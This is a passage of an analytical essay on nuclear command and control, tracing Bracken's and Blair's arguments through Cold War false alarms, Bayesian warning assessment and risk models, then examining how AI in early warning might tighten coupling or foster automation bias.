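# Tightly Coupled Nuclear Command and Control as a Warning for AI

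## Bracken's argument: how warning systems and nuclear forces became tightly coupled

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links by which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In 1983 the American defence analyst Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* that the United States and the Soviet Union had connected their warning systems to their weapons so closely that a small disturbance in one part could spread through the whole system. Ten years later Bruce Blair argued that plans to launch within minutes of a warning made war by mistake a real possibility. AI has revived both arguments. One worry is the use of AI within NC3, and the other is that rival automated systems might escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, in a hypothetical "flash war".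 How much of the nuclear argument does the historical record support, and how much of that applies to AI?

### From sensor to weapon

Bracken wrote mostly about the American system. *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (Carter 1985) divides that system into command posts, sensors, communications links and the procedures for using them. Satellites detected the heat of missile exhaust, and radars picked up missiles in flight. Their data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado, and from there to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If senior officers believed the warning, they took it to the president. An order to fire would go out as a short encrypted message.

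All of this had to happen very quickly. A land-based missile took about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine just off the coast took about ten. As Carter pointed out, early warning could do almost nothing for the population in that time. It could get the bombers and flying command posts off the ground before the warheads arrived and give the president some idea of the size of the attack.

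Commanders also had to balance two duties, never firing without an authentic order (negative control) and being able to fire reliably when one came (positive control). An alert, or raised state of readiness, shifts the balance towards positive control as crews go to their aircraft, commanders disperse the bombers, and some peacetime checks on the forces lapse. Predelegation shifts it further because the president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in case an attack kills the leadership or cuts it off.

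### Perrow's two conditions

Bracken's central term, tight coupling, is also one of two properties in a well-known theory of accidents by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In his later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he says the two properties together make serious accidents hard to avoid. The first is complex interaction, which means that parts of the system affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps cannot wait, they come in a fixed order, and there is little slack, so a failure reaches other parts before anyone can stop it.

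Complexity and tight coupling are each easier to manage alone. Engineers can understand how a dam fails even though it is tightly coupled, and a dean at a university, which is complex, usually has time to retract a bad decision. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant was both complex and tightly coupled. Four things failed there, and the operators could have dealt easily with any one of them. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted.

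Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the design, though he stresses that they may still be rare. His theory is hard to refute because it gives no expected rate of accidents, so decades without an accidental nuclear war do not contradict it. Proponents of the rival high reliability theory hold that training, learning from experience and a strong safety culture can keep dangerous systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. According to Perrow, who was judging a test of his own theory, high reliability theory fared worse.

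### False warnings inside one country

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, a chapter adapted from his 1983 book, Bracken calls the move from loose to tight coupling the greatest single change in nuclear forces in twenty-five years. He argues that ordinary armies survive because they are loosely coupled, so a general can lose one part of the force and save the rest. Nuclear forces lack this margin because a single enemy submarine might destroy much of a country's bomber fleet or kill its leaders. Planners therefore try to manage every small threat from the centre, relying on immediate warning and prearranged reactions.

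On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a Soviet missile attack, and the same picture appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Bracken writes that missile and submarine bases across the country automatically switched to a higher level of alert.

Bracken attributes the alert to an operator's mistake, and newspapers at the time reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, that was a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation passed into the live warning display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. That is much closer to Perrow's unforeseen interaction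 than loading the wrong tape, which is a simple fault with a simple remedy.

In the second case, on 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer sent out routine messages that should have shown 000 missiles launched but had twos in place of some of the zeros. SAC saw reports of first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, about a hundred B-52s by Bracken's count, and started the engines. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. The error recurred three days later. The Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent chip and poor message design, although the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

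Staff caught both false warnings by comparing them with other sources. In 1980 the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. For 1979 the National Security Archive relies on a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. In it, an aide phones the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski means to wake the president, the aide calls again to say that other warning systems have detected no launches. In both years the fault was in the computers that processed and passed on the warning, and it did not affect the sensors. This separation between computers and sensors is a form of loose coupling, and it was the main reason staff could tell that the warnings were false.

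Carter thought the 1980 alarm was unimportant in itself, because the numbers changed too erratically to resemble an attack and the world was calm. He worried about a less obvious malfunction at a tenser moment. The 1979 alert was closer to that than the 1980 one, because the display showed a simulated attack that programmers had written to resemble a real one.

Bracken concedes that a single failure in peacetime is extremely unlikely to cause nuclear war, and less likely to than in the 1950s, because each new layer of warning brought new cross-checks. He notes that NORAD safely handled about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. He worries about several errors occurring at once during a crisis, when there are too many possible combinations for any designer to plan for. On that reading, the two alerts are evidence of how far and how fast a disturbance travels, but much weaker evidence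 that it would ever lead to a launch.

### Two systems watching each other

Warning systems also tie rivals to each other. Each side watches the other's forces, so a precaution on one side soon appears in the other's intelligence reports. The second side may not know what the precaution means, but wrongly ignoring it could be disastrous, so the second side takes a precaution of its own, which the first side then sees. Bracken even says that American and Soviet forces had in certain respects become one gigantic system.

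His example is from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, from where they could have hit bomber bases or Washington with minimal warning. The US Navy's underwater listening network tracked them. SAC raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft to let Moscow know that the US had noticed. The Soviets apparently detected this almost at once, by satellite or other means, and the submarines soon went back to their usual stations.

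The exchange that Bracken describes in most detail ended well. Fast detection let each government send the other a fairly clear signal, and the coupling damped the disturbance. Bracken replies that the episode stayed below a threshold. There was one kind of threat and one kind of response, and Soviet observers could see that American submarines in port were not moving. Above the threshold, he argues, many forces move together, headquarters receive more reports than they can handle, programmed responses begin, and precautions start to look like preparation for a strike. This is plausible, but he offers no nuclear example of it.

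The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 raised the same fear. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers, seeing American forces go on alert, might start a chain reaction, and one official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Five days after the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It remains unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert while it was happening or Brezhnev's staff had read about it in American newspapers.

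More countries now keep watch. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) counts the national command systems of at least eighteen countries, nine of them nuclear-armed, as part of the structure.

### Coincidence as evidence

On the night of 5 November 1956 the danger came from inference. Britain and France had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, Hungary was in revolt against Soviet rule, and Moscow had that day suggested joint military action at Suez to Washington. Four reports then arrived more or less together, as Bracken tells it:

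| Report | What was happening |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey, Turkish air force on alert | A flock of swans on radar |
| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort for the Syrian president, on his way home from Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria, at a height only Soviet fighters could reach | Mechanical failure |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A long-scheduled exercise |

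General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's operations plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

People, not a computer network, connected these four sources, by treating the fact that the reports came together as a sign that they had a common cause. Bracken argues that a larger sensor network will produce more such coincidences, and a simple calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose each source independently produces a false report on one day in a hundred. With ten sources, two or more false reports fall on the same day about 0.4 per cent of the time. With a hundred sources, this happens on about 26 per cent of days, roughly sixty times as often.

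But extra sources also make it easier to disprove an alarm, as happened in 1979 and 1980. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone has time to check and on how much else is happening. In a crisis, some of the movements that sensors detect will be real parts of a deliberate alert, and headquarters may not be able to tell them from false signals like the swans.

### Alerts, predelegation and the problem of stopping

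In peacetime, procedures slow everything down, and errors tend to die out before they do harm. An alert partly removes those procedures. "That, after all, is what it means to go on alert," Bracken writes. He imagines a political crisis that leads to an alert and then to mutual alerting, until one side disperses its warheads from storage, attacks the other's submarines with conventional weapons or interferes with its satellites. By then, he thinks, leaders would see their choice as one between striking first and striking second, rather than between war and peace.

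Predelegation applies if fighting starts. A January 1985 essay in The New York Review of Books summarises the chain of command described in Bracken's book. Authority runs from the president through the secretary of defence to five large military commands, then to individual units, and it rests with the highest surviving link. If SAC loses contact with the president, it may act on its own, and if bomber pilots lose contact with SAC, they may do the same. Under this arrangement, "destroying the button has the same result as pushing it," so an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leadership.

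The drawback is that nobody may be able to end the war. An order to attack is the easiest message to get through damaged communications, but to arrange a ceasefire Moscow would have to negotiate with each of the five commands separately, perhaps while its own command was fragmented. Carter also asked who would be left to help stop the fighting if American missiles destroyed the Soviet leadership.

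The actual rules were secret, and it is uncertain how far down the chain of command this authority went. In Carter's account, the bombers fly to holding points and return to base if no order reaches them, rather than the pilots going ahead on their own. Predelegation near the top is better supported. General Nathan Twining, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 1966 that common sense required it in case Washington was destroyed. Bracken's argument about ending a war requires only predelegation near the top, since five independent commands are enough to make a ceasefire very difficult.

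Perrow found a similar conflict in risky systems generally. Tight coupling requires decisions to be made at the centre, because only people there can see the whole system, but complexity requires them to be made by people on the spot, who can make sense of small faults. Predelegation gives people on the spot the power to fire when they know least about the rest of the war. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, proposes banning it except under high or extreme alert. That would remove the risk in ordinary times, when Bracken thinks it is smallest, but not during high alerts, which he fears most.

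### Was 1914 a war by mechanism?

Bracken uses July 1914 as an example of mutual alerts that did end in war. Europe's armies had interlocking mobilisation plans, he argues, and once the first orders went out, each alert moved the continent towards war and couldn't be reversed, even though nothing had malfunctioned. The essay in The New York Review of Books describes the role of railway planning in Russia's decision. Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, but General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the general staff's mobilisation section, objected that a partial call-up would wreck the plans for a full one, and the Tsar approved full mobilisation.

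Many historians doubt that events took control away from the politicians in this way. Barbara Tuchman gave the timetables a similar role in *The Guns of August* (1962), and The National Interest's *The Great War* treats her interpretation as mistaken, though valuable during the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes a more careful objection in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), an exchange of essays by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. He accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that would normally have produced an agreement, but he argues that military measures had started that process. Until 29 July, the German government believed that Russia was bluffing. That day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had partially mobilised against Austria, and at three the next morning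 he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution.

The Russians also acted deliberately. At meetings on 24 and 25 July, their government approved preparations for mobilisation and tried to keep them secret. Trachtenberg takes the secrecy as a sign that it knew how dangerous the preparations were. Dale Copeland, replying to him in the same exchange, rejects the mechanism almost entirely. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it expected Russia to grow too strong, and that the order in which the armies mobilised is a distraction. If Copeland is right, the German government chose the war of 1914, and the case does not support Bracken's argument.

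Much of Bracken's argument would hold even if his reading of 1914 were wrong. Neither the spread of false warnings through American forces in 1979 and 1980 nor the misreading of the swans depends on any interpretation of 1914. The claim about a mutual spiral would be weakened most, because 1914 was its main historical example and the submarine episode of 1978 is evidence against it.

The danger in Trachtenberg's version is more modest and arguably more realistic. Leaders raise alerts on purpose, because taking a risk makes their resolve convincing, and in doing so they relax the checks that would catch a false warning. Bracken himself expected a future dangerous alert to begin as a demonstration of resolve. Leaders also have less time now. Bethmann had a night to reverse his policy, and it was still too late. Bracken reckoned that if the 1980 alarm had lasted a little longer, aides would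 have woken the president to tell him he had fourteen minutes to leave the White House and choose a plan of retaliation.

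## Blair's argument: decisions in minutes on uncertain warning

Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer for the American silo-based Minuteman missile in the early 1970s, came to think that both superpowers had built their forces around decisions about as short as the fourteen minutes of the 1980 alarm. *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (Blair, 1993) drew on his talks with American and Russian experts, including Russian officers who had served in missile units and on submarines. While Bracken had mostly asked how a disturbance spreads through tightly coupled forces, Blair asked what leaders would do when they received a report of attack that might be false.

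### Why both sides would want to fire early

Blair's argument starts with the command system. A few warheads could kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces, and the order to retaliate might then never go out. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, called this weakness a closely guarded secret on both sides. A country that cannot count on retaliating after an attack has to prepare to retaliate on sensor reports, before the warheads land. This practice, called launch on warning, leaves leaders only minutes to judge whether the reports are true.

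Launch on warning might also fail, because missiles from a submarine near the coast could destroy Washington before anyone had reached the president. In Blair's account, planners on both sides therefore came to prefer striking first in a crisis, while their leaders and communications were still intact.

American war plans added to the pressure to launch quickly. Blair says Strategic Air Command assigned critical Soviet targets to silo missiles that would survive only if crews launched them on warning, so a president who waited would lose the means to carry out the plan. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch".

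Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) support much of this on the American side. In 1968, SAC planners thought firing on warning was the best military response to one kind of submarine attack, but politically unacceptable. By October 1979, the war plan included an option to launch the Minuteman missiles "under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning. Officials objected throughout. In a 1978 study, the Pentagon conceded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that he shouldn't have to. William Odom, a White House aide, wrote in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough to show whether the missiles were under attack, and that the option was aimed largely at Soviet silos that would be empty by then.

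Supporters thought the option to launch on warning could be useful even if no president ever chose it. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that an attack on the silos would look unattractive to Soviet planners if the missiles might already have been launched when the warheads arrived. President Reagan's directive kept this ambiguity, saying that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but that Moscow should remain unsure. The records show an option with strong pressure behind it rather than a settled policy. Blair argued that SAC's targeting had made launch on warning a necessity, whatever the White House said.

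### From detection to launch

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, puts the flight time of a missile from a submarine at fifteen minutes. In the most urgent cases, the American response would go like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Warning crews make a preliminary assessment after the first satellite and radar reports | 3 minutes |
| The head of Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds |
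| The president decides | 6 minutes or less |
| The Pentagon checks the president's code and sends the order, and crews fire up to 400 silo missiles | Under 5 minutes |

These steps add up to a little under fifteen minutes, about the flight time of the submarine missile. That leaves almost no time to get the president and his advisers onto the same call. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, gives a slightly looser limit of "at most twelve minutes" for the president's decision. A 1981 Pentagon report, among the records from the National Security Archive, allowed three and a half minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system, and found no combination of equipment and procedures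 fast enough.

Blair calls the result "jamming" the president, which means pressing him to approve retaliation at once. Commanders can relieve the pressure by starting the process earlier, sometimes before a missile has left the ground, but then they start it on weaker evidence. According to Blair, no Cold War false alarm reached the president. But in the decade or so before 2018, as Asian countries and Iran tested more missiles, presidents were told of ambiguous threats several times.

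According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the current posture reply that the United States has forces that would survive an attack and that nothing obliges a president to launch. Blair agreed about the submarines, which can wait months for orders, so he proposed giving up the silo missiles altogether. The remaining dispute is whether a president who is told he has six minutes would feel free not to launch.

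### Any two of three

The time limit would matter less if the warning were certain. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair's description of how NORAD assessed warnings. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (a judgement of how likely an attack was in the first place). Positive indications from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

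In calm times, NORAD needed reports of missiles from both a satellite and a radar before it would report an attack with high confidence. In a crisis, strategic intelligence might already point towards war, and a report from one sensor could then be enough. NORAD also feared that a sensor might be sabotaged or jammed, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. Intelligence that pointed towards war, combined with a broken radar, could therefore lead to a high-confidence report of an attack.

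Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it possible to check this reasoning. In its simplest form:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if the attack is real ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)

If, for illustration, each sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990.

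| Probability of attack beforehand | False-alarm probability | Alarms | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (calm) | 0.001 | One | About 0.1% |
| One in a million (calm) | 0.001 | Two, independent | About 50% |
| 1% (crisis) | 0.001 | One | About 91% |
| 1% (crisis) | 0.1 | One | About 9% |

In calm times, even two alarms raise the probability of an attack only to about a half, because two simultaneous false alarms (0.001 × 0.001) are as rare as an attack. This result assumes that the sensors are independent. In a declassified report, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the probability of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That may be true of the sensors themselves, but if their data pass through the same faulty computer, the second alarm adds very little evidence of an attack.

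The third row partly supports NORAD, since it makes sense to require less evidence from the sensors if an attack really is more likely. But the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about ten thousand, while the alarm multiplies them by only 990. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the 1 per cent estimate, which is somebody's judgement, based partly on seeing the other side's forces go on alert. Those forces may be reacting to one's own alert, as Bracken feared.

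A crisis may also make false alarms more common. More aircraft and ships are moving, someone may be jamming a radar, and crews who expect missiles are more likely to think they see them. If the false-alarm probability rises to 0.1, as in the last row, the odds change from ten to one in favour of a real attack to ten to one against. Nobody has measured the false-alarm probability in a crisis, because there have been almost no nuclear crises. Even if the probability of a real attack is 91 per cent, there is one chance in eleven that a country launching in response to the warning would be starting the war.

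### How often the alarm went off

NORAD handled warnings in three stages. An indication from one sensor system led to a missile display conference, where operators investigated. If a second system supported the indication, they called a threat assessment conference. Only a high-confidence assessment led to a missile attack conference, which brought in the president.

From 1977 through 1983 there were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, 999 in all. (Bracken's figure of 1,500 false alarms in 1979–1982 must include something broader, since even the four busiest years in this series total only 808.) There were six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years, so fewer than one first-stage alarm in a hundred reached the second stage. No missile attack conference, the third stage, is known to have taken place. This is good evidence that the filter worked in peacetime,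 but it is about forty years old, because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s, and it covers no crisis in which NORAD would have relaxed the rule.

Barrett and colleagues used these counts to estimate the yearly probability of inadvertent war, in which American or Russian leaders launch in the mistaken belief that they are under attack. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause an accident. For inadvertent war, a false alarm has to occur and reach the level of a missile attack conference, and a leader has to decide to launch. They treated alarms as random events with a constant average rate, multiplied each rate by the probabilities of the later failures, and added the results for the different paths. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. For the yearly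 probability of a crisis, for example, they took 2 per cent as most likely, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years.

In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes they have to decide and y is the average number of minutes operators take to resolve an alarm. With the model's central values for the United States in a crisis, that chance is about 0.3 per cent for an apparent attack by land-based missiles and about 40 per cent for one from submarines. This is why, in the model, keeping each side's missile submarines far from the other's coast cuts the median risk by about two-thirds.

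Their preprint gives a mean of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fall between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

The weakest input is the leader's decision, on which there are almost no data. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability of launching from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm times they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which a leader apparently received such a warning and did not launch. From that case, their formula gave an average of one third. It is hard to believe that a president would launch in response to one false alarm in three during a calm period. They acknowledge that the method probably overstates some probabilities, while the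 model leaves out other routes to war, and they advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value. Other estimates are no better supported. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes estimates across the field as based largely on intuition and ranging from zero to certainty.

### What Soviet commanders would have done

Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Soviet procedures worked much like American ones, and Blair wrote that Moscow had followed the American lead in adopting launch on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He argues that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos. The Soviet Union also lacked radars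 far enough forward to give its leaders time to act, and satellites would not have helped much.

The Soviet procedure had two separate commands. In peacetime the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If an alarm reached the General Staff and looked valid, the duty officer would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, who could agree to send a "preliminary command". This connected the system but did not launch anything. The leaders could order a launch only after the General Staff received confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then they could decide not to launch, for instance if there had been a single explosion that looked like an accident. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union hardened its forces so that it could fire during an attack, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions.

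The first explosions might still kill the leaders, which is the danger Blair begins with. Part of the Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system of command missiles that could send the launch order directly to individual silos. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to give that order if it detected nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the main command post were gone. Blair described this "dead hand" as automated retaliation. According to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support and the system never operated that way. A person would therefore still have had to judge the situation, though how much freedom that person had is unknown.

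If Podvig is right, Blair's argument has a gap. Fragile command gives a country a reason to launch on warning, but the country can instead make sure that someone could still launch after an attack. Doing so removes much of the danger from false warnings, though whoever staffs the reserve command post then becomes a source of danger.

Podvig applies the same reasoning to the two best-known Soviet and Russian false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, saw no launch in the visual image and reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov's reasons fit Bayes' rule rather well. He thought a surprise attack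 was unlikely even in that tense autumn, he expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable.

Podvig thinks a catastrophe would have been "extremely unlikely" even without Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig reasons that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and that the most serious step open to the leadership was the preliminary command.

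On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for sending the preliminary command. Podvig doubts this and cites evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Blair also came to doubt it. In his 2014 review, he relayed the account of a Russian general who had been on duty. According to the general, the alarm ended before anyone contacted Yeltsin, who then re-enacted the event to look tough during the war in Chechnya.

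This affects the risk model, which has 1995 as its only case of a leader holding back. Removing that case would raise the estimate, because with no cases the formula returns to an average of one half. But Podvig's account suggests a lower risk, since a leader who has to wait for explosions cannot launch on a false alarm alone.

Podvig's evidence is limited because Soviet documents on accidents hardly exist, and he relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He was also more worried about an earlier period, when *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) warned that Russia's warning network was breaking down and that this raised the risk of accidental war. Russian doctrine has changed since then. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of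 aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep opponents guessing and that the basic procedure is unchanged, but he accepts that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

### Sagan and the quiet record

Neither superpower launched on a false alarm, as high reliability theory would predict. But Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives evidence against the theory, including a case from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when SAC hurried its first Minuteman missiles into service in Montana. The secretary of the Air Force assured President Kennedy that special safety arrangements meant the missiles would take hours to launch, but according to the National Security Archive, crews could have launched them immediately. Sagan found that SAC and its contractors had improvised their own procedures and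 seriously weakened the missiles' safety. The crisis had strained the safeguards when the country most needed them, without the president's knowledge.

The theory also relies on learning from mistakes. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar unit, showing the equipment to a visiting party official, ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The warning of a simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and the army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 another Soviet unit's computers processed a calibration trajectory as a real American missile. Eight months later NORAD's test data got into its live displays. NORAD had presumably never heard of the two Soviet mistakes, so it could hardly have learned from them. Podvig, citing Sagan, thinks secrecy limits learning even within one country's nuclear forces.

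Some of the Soviet record supports the optimists. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and operators at all but one recognised it as an error. But Podvig attributes part of this kind of good judgement to poor equipment, which operators had learned to distrust. They might have trusted a better system more, and its rare false alarms would then have been harder to dismiss.

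The absence of inadvertent nuclear war sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. Barrett and colleagues counted 37 years, from 1975 to 2012, with the same basic systems and no inadvertent war. If the yearly probability had been above 8 per cent, a quiet period that long would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Including the years since then lowers the limit to about 6 per cent. Below that limit, the record gives little evidence for choosing between estimates. A yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a 69 per cent chance of 37 years without war, and a risk a hundred times smaller gives a 99.6 per cent chance, which is less than one and a half times as high.

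Most of those years were also calm, and Blair's two-of-three rule is most dangerous in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues count one clear nuclear crisis between Washington and Moscow, in 1962, which lasted 13 days as a political confrontation or 30 days as a military alert. Because that one crisis ended without war, the same calculation rules out a probability of war per crisis above 95 per cent, but nothing lower.

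## AI inside nuclear command and control: where it tightens or loosens the coupling

The computers that spread the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 followed fixed rules. Specialists disagree about whether such software counts as AI, which probably explains why they also disagree about how much AI there is in NC3 today. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for applying AI to intelligence imagery, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command system. But *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report on an expert workshop, and Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) both describe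 AI as already in use in early warning. Both count rule-based software, which applies instructions that programmers have written, as AI. Shanahan presumably means machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from data.

### From sensor to order

The public evidence is mostly American. The Federation of American Scientists and Mishra and Reiner between them give roughly this picture for 2025:

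| Step | Documented use | Proposed or under study |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rule-based software identifies missile launches and trajectories, and people check the result | Machine learning that recognises complex signals |
| Fusion of sources | Rule-based software combines warning data from several command centres; NORAD's Pathfinder combines more than 300 sensors | Adding reports from human intelligence |
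| Assessment | Little public evidence | Predicting what an adversary will do |
| Options for the leader | Little public evidence | Drafting war plans and supporting the choice between them |
| Transmission | Little public evidence | Verifying identities and signals; working when communications fail |

Fewer uses of AI are documented towards the president's end of the chain. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", but also that there was a gap to bridge before AI could enter the nuclear systems themselves. The workshop's participants said that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI in operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are getting lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continues on the cybersecurity of NC3.

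*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mainly data that confirmed their belief in American aggressiveness, and its biased estimates contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. Under a rule like NORAD's, an error in assessment is especially serious because one false sensor report would then be enough for a high-confidence warning.

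An AI model that drafts response options could do harm even without a false warning. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. He worries in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. Presidents already choose from plans that other people have prepared, so the new risk is that nobody on the staff can explain why an option is missing.

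### One model reading several sensors

Staff recognised the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because the sensors did not support what the computers were showing. They could make this check because data from different sensors stayed in separate systems, although this also meant that nobody could see all the data together. NORAD's Pathfinder now combines the data, and operators can assess threats faster, as Mishra and Reiner report. But if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single error can look like two confirmations and satisfy NORAD's two-out-of-three rule.

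The effect can be large even if the model rarely fails. In the earlier example with invented figures, two independent alarms in calm times meant about a 50 per cent chance of a real attack. If a shared model misread both sensors' data on one in ten thousand quiet occasions, the same two alarms would look identical on the display but would mean a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time.

Fusion can also expose errors, since a program with all the data can detect when a satellite reports a missile that radar does not show. The effect of fusion depends largely on whether operators can still see each sensor's data without going through the model. No public source shows whether NORAD's operators can do this for nuclear warning.

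A model would also be hard to train because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, there are hardly any real data on nuclear war. Developers would presumably rely on simulations, and a model trained on them might well have mistaken the simulated attack of 1979 for a real one.

### A person who depends on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop cited a considerable literature on it, including evidence that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. They also expected people who rely on machines to lose the skills needed to overrule them. Some participants thought older politicians would distrust AI, while others said leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do.

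The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, who rejected the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, credits his judgement with preventing a computer error from leading to a nuclear exchange, and argues that the trend in military AI is weakening this human safeguard. Podvig doubts that Petrov's judgement prevented a nuclear exchange, but his account gives some support to the concern about AI. He attributed Soviet operators' good judgement partly to distrust of their equipment, and a good AI system would give operators less reason for distrust.

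NORAD's staff regularly dismissed first-stage alarms during the Cold War. If AI filtered out most such alarms, crews would also have little practice rejecting them, and the few false alarms that got through would be the ones the model had mistakenly classified as real.

### What quicker checking would be worth

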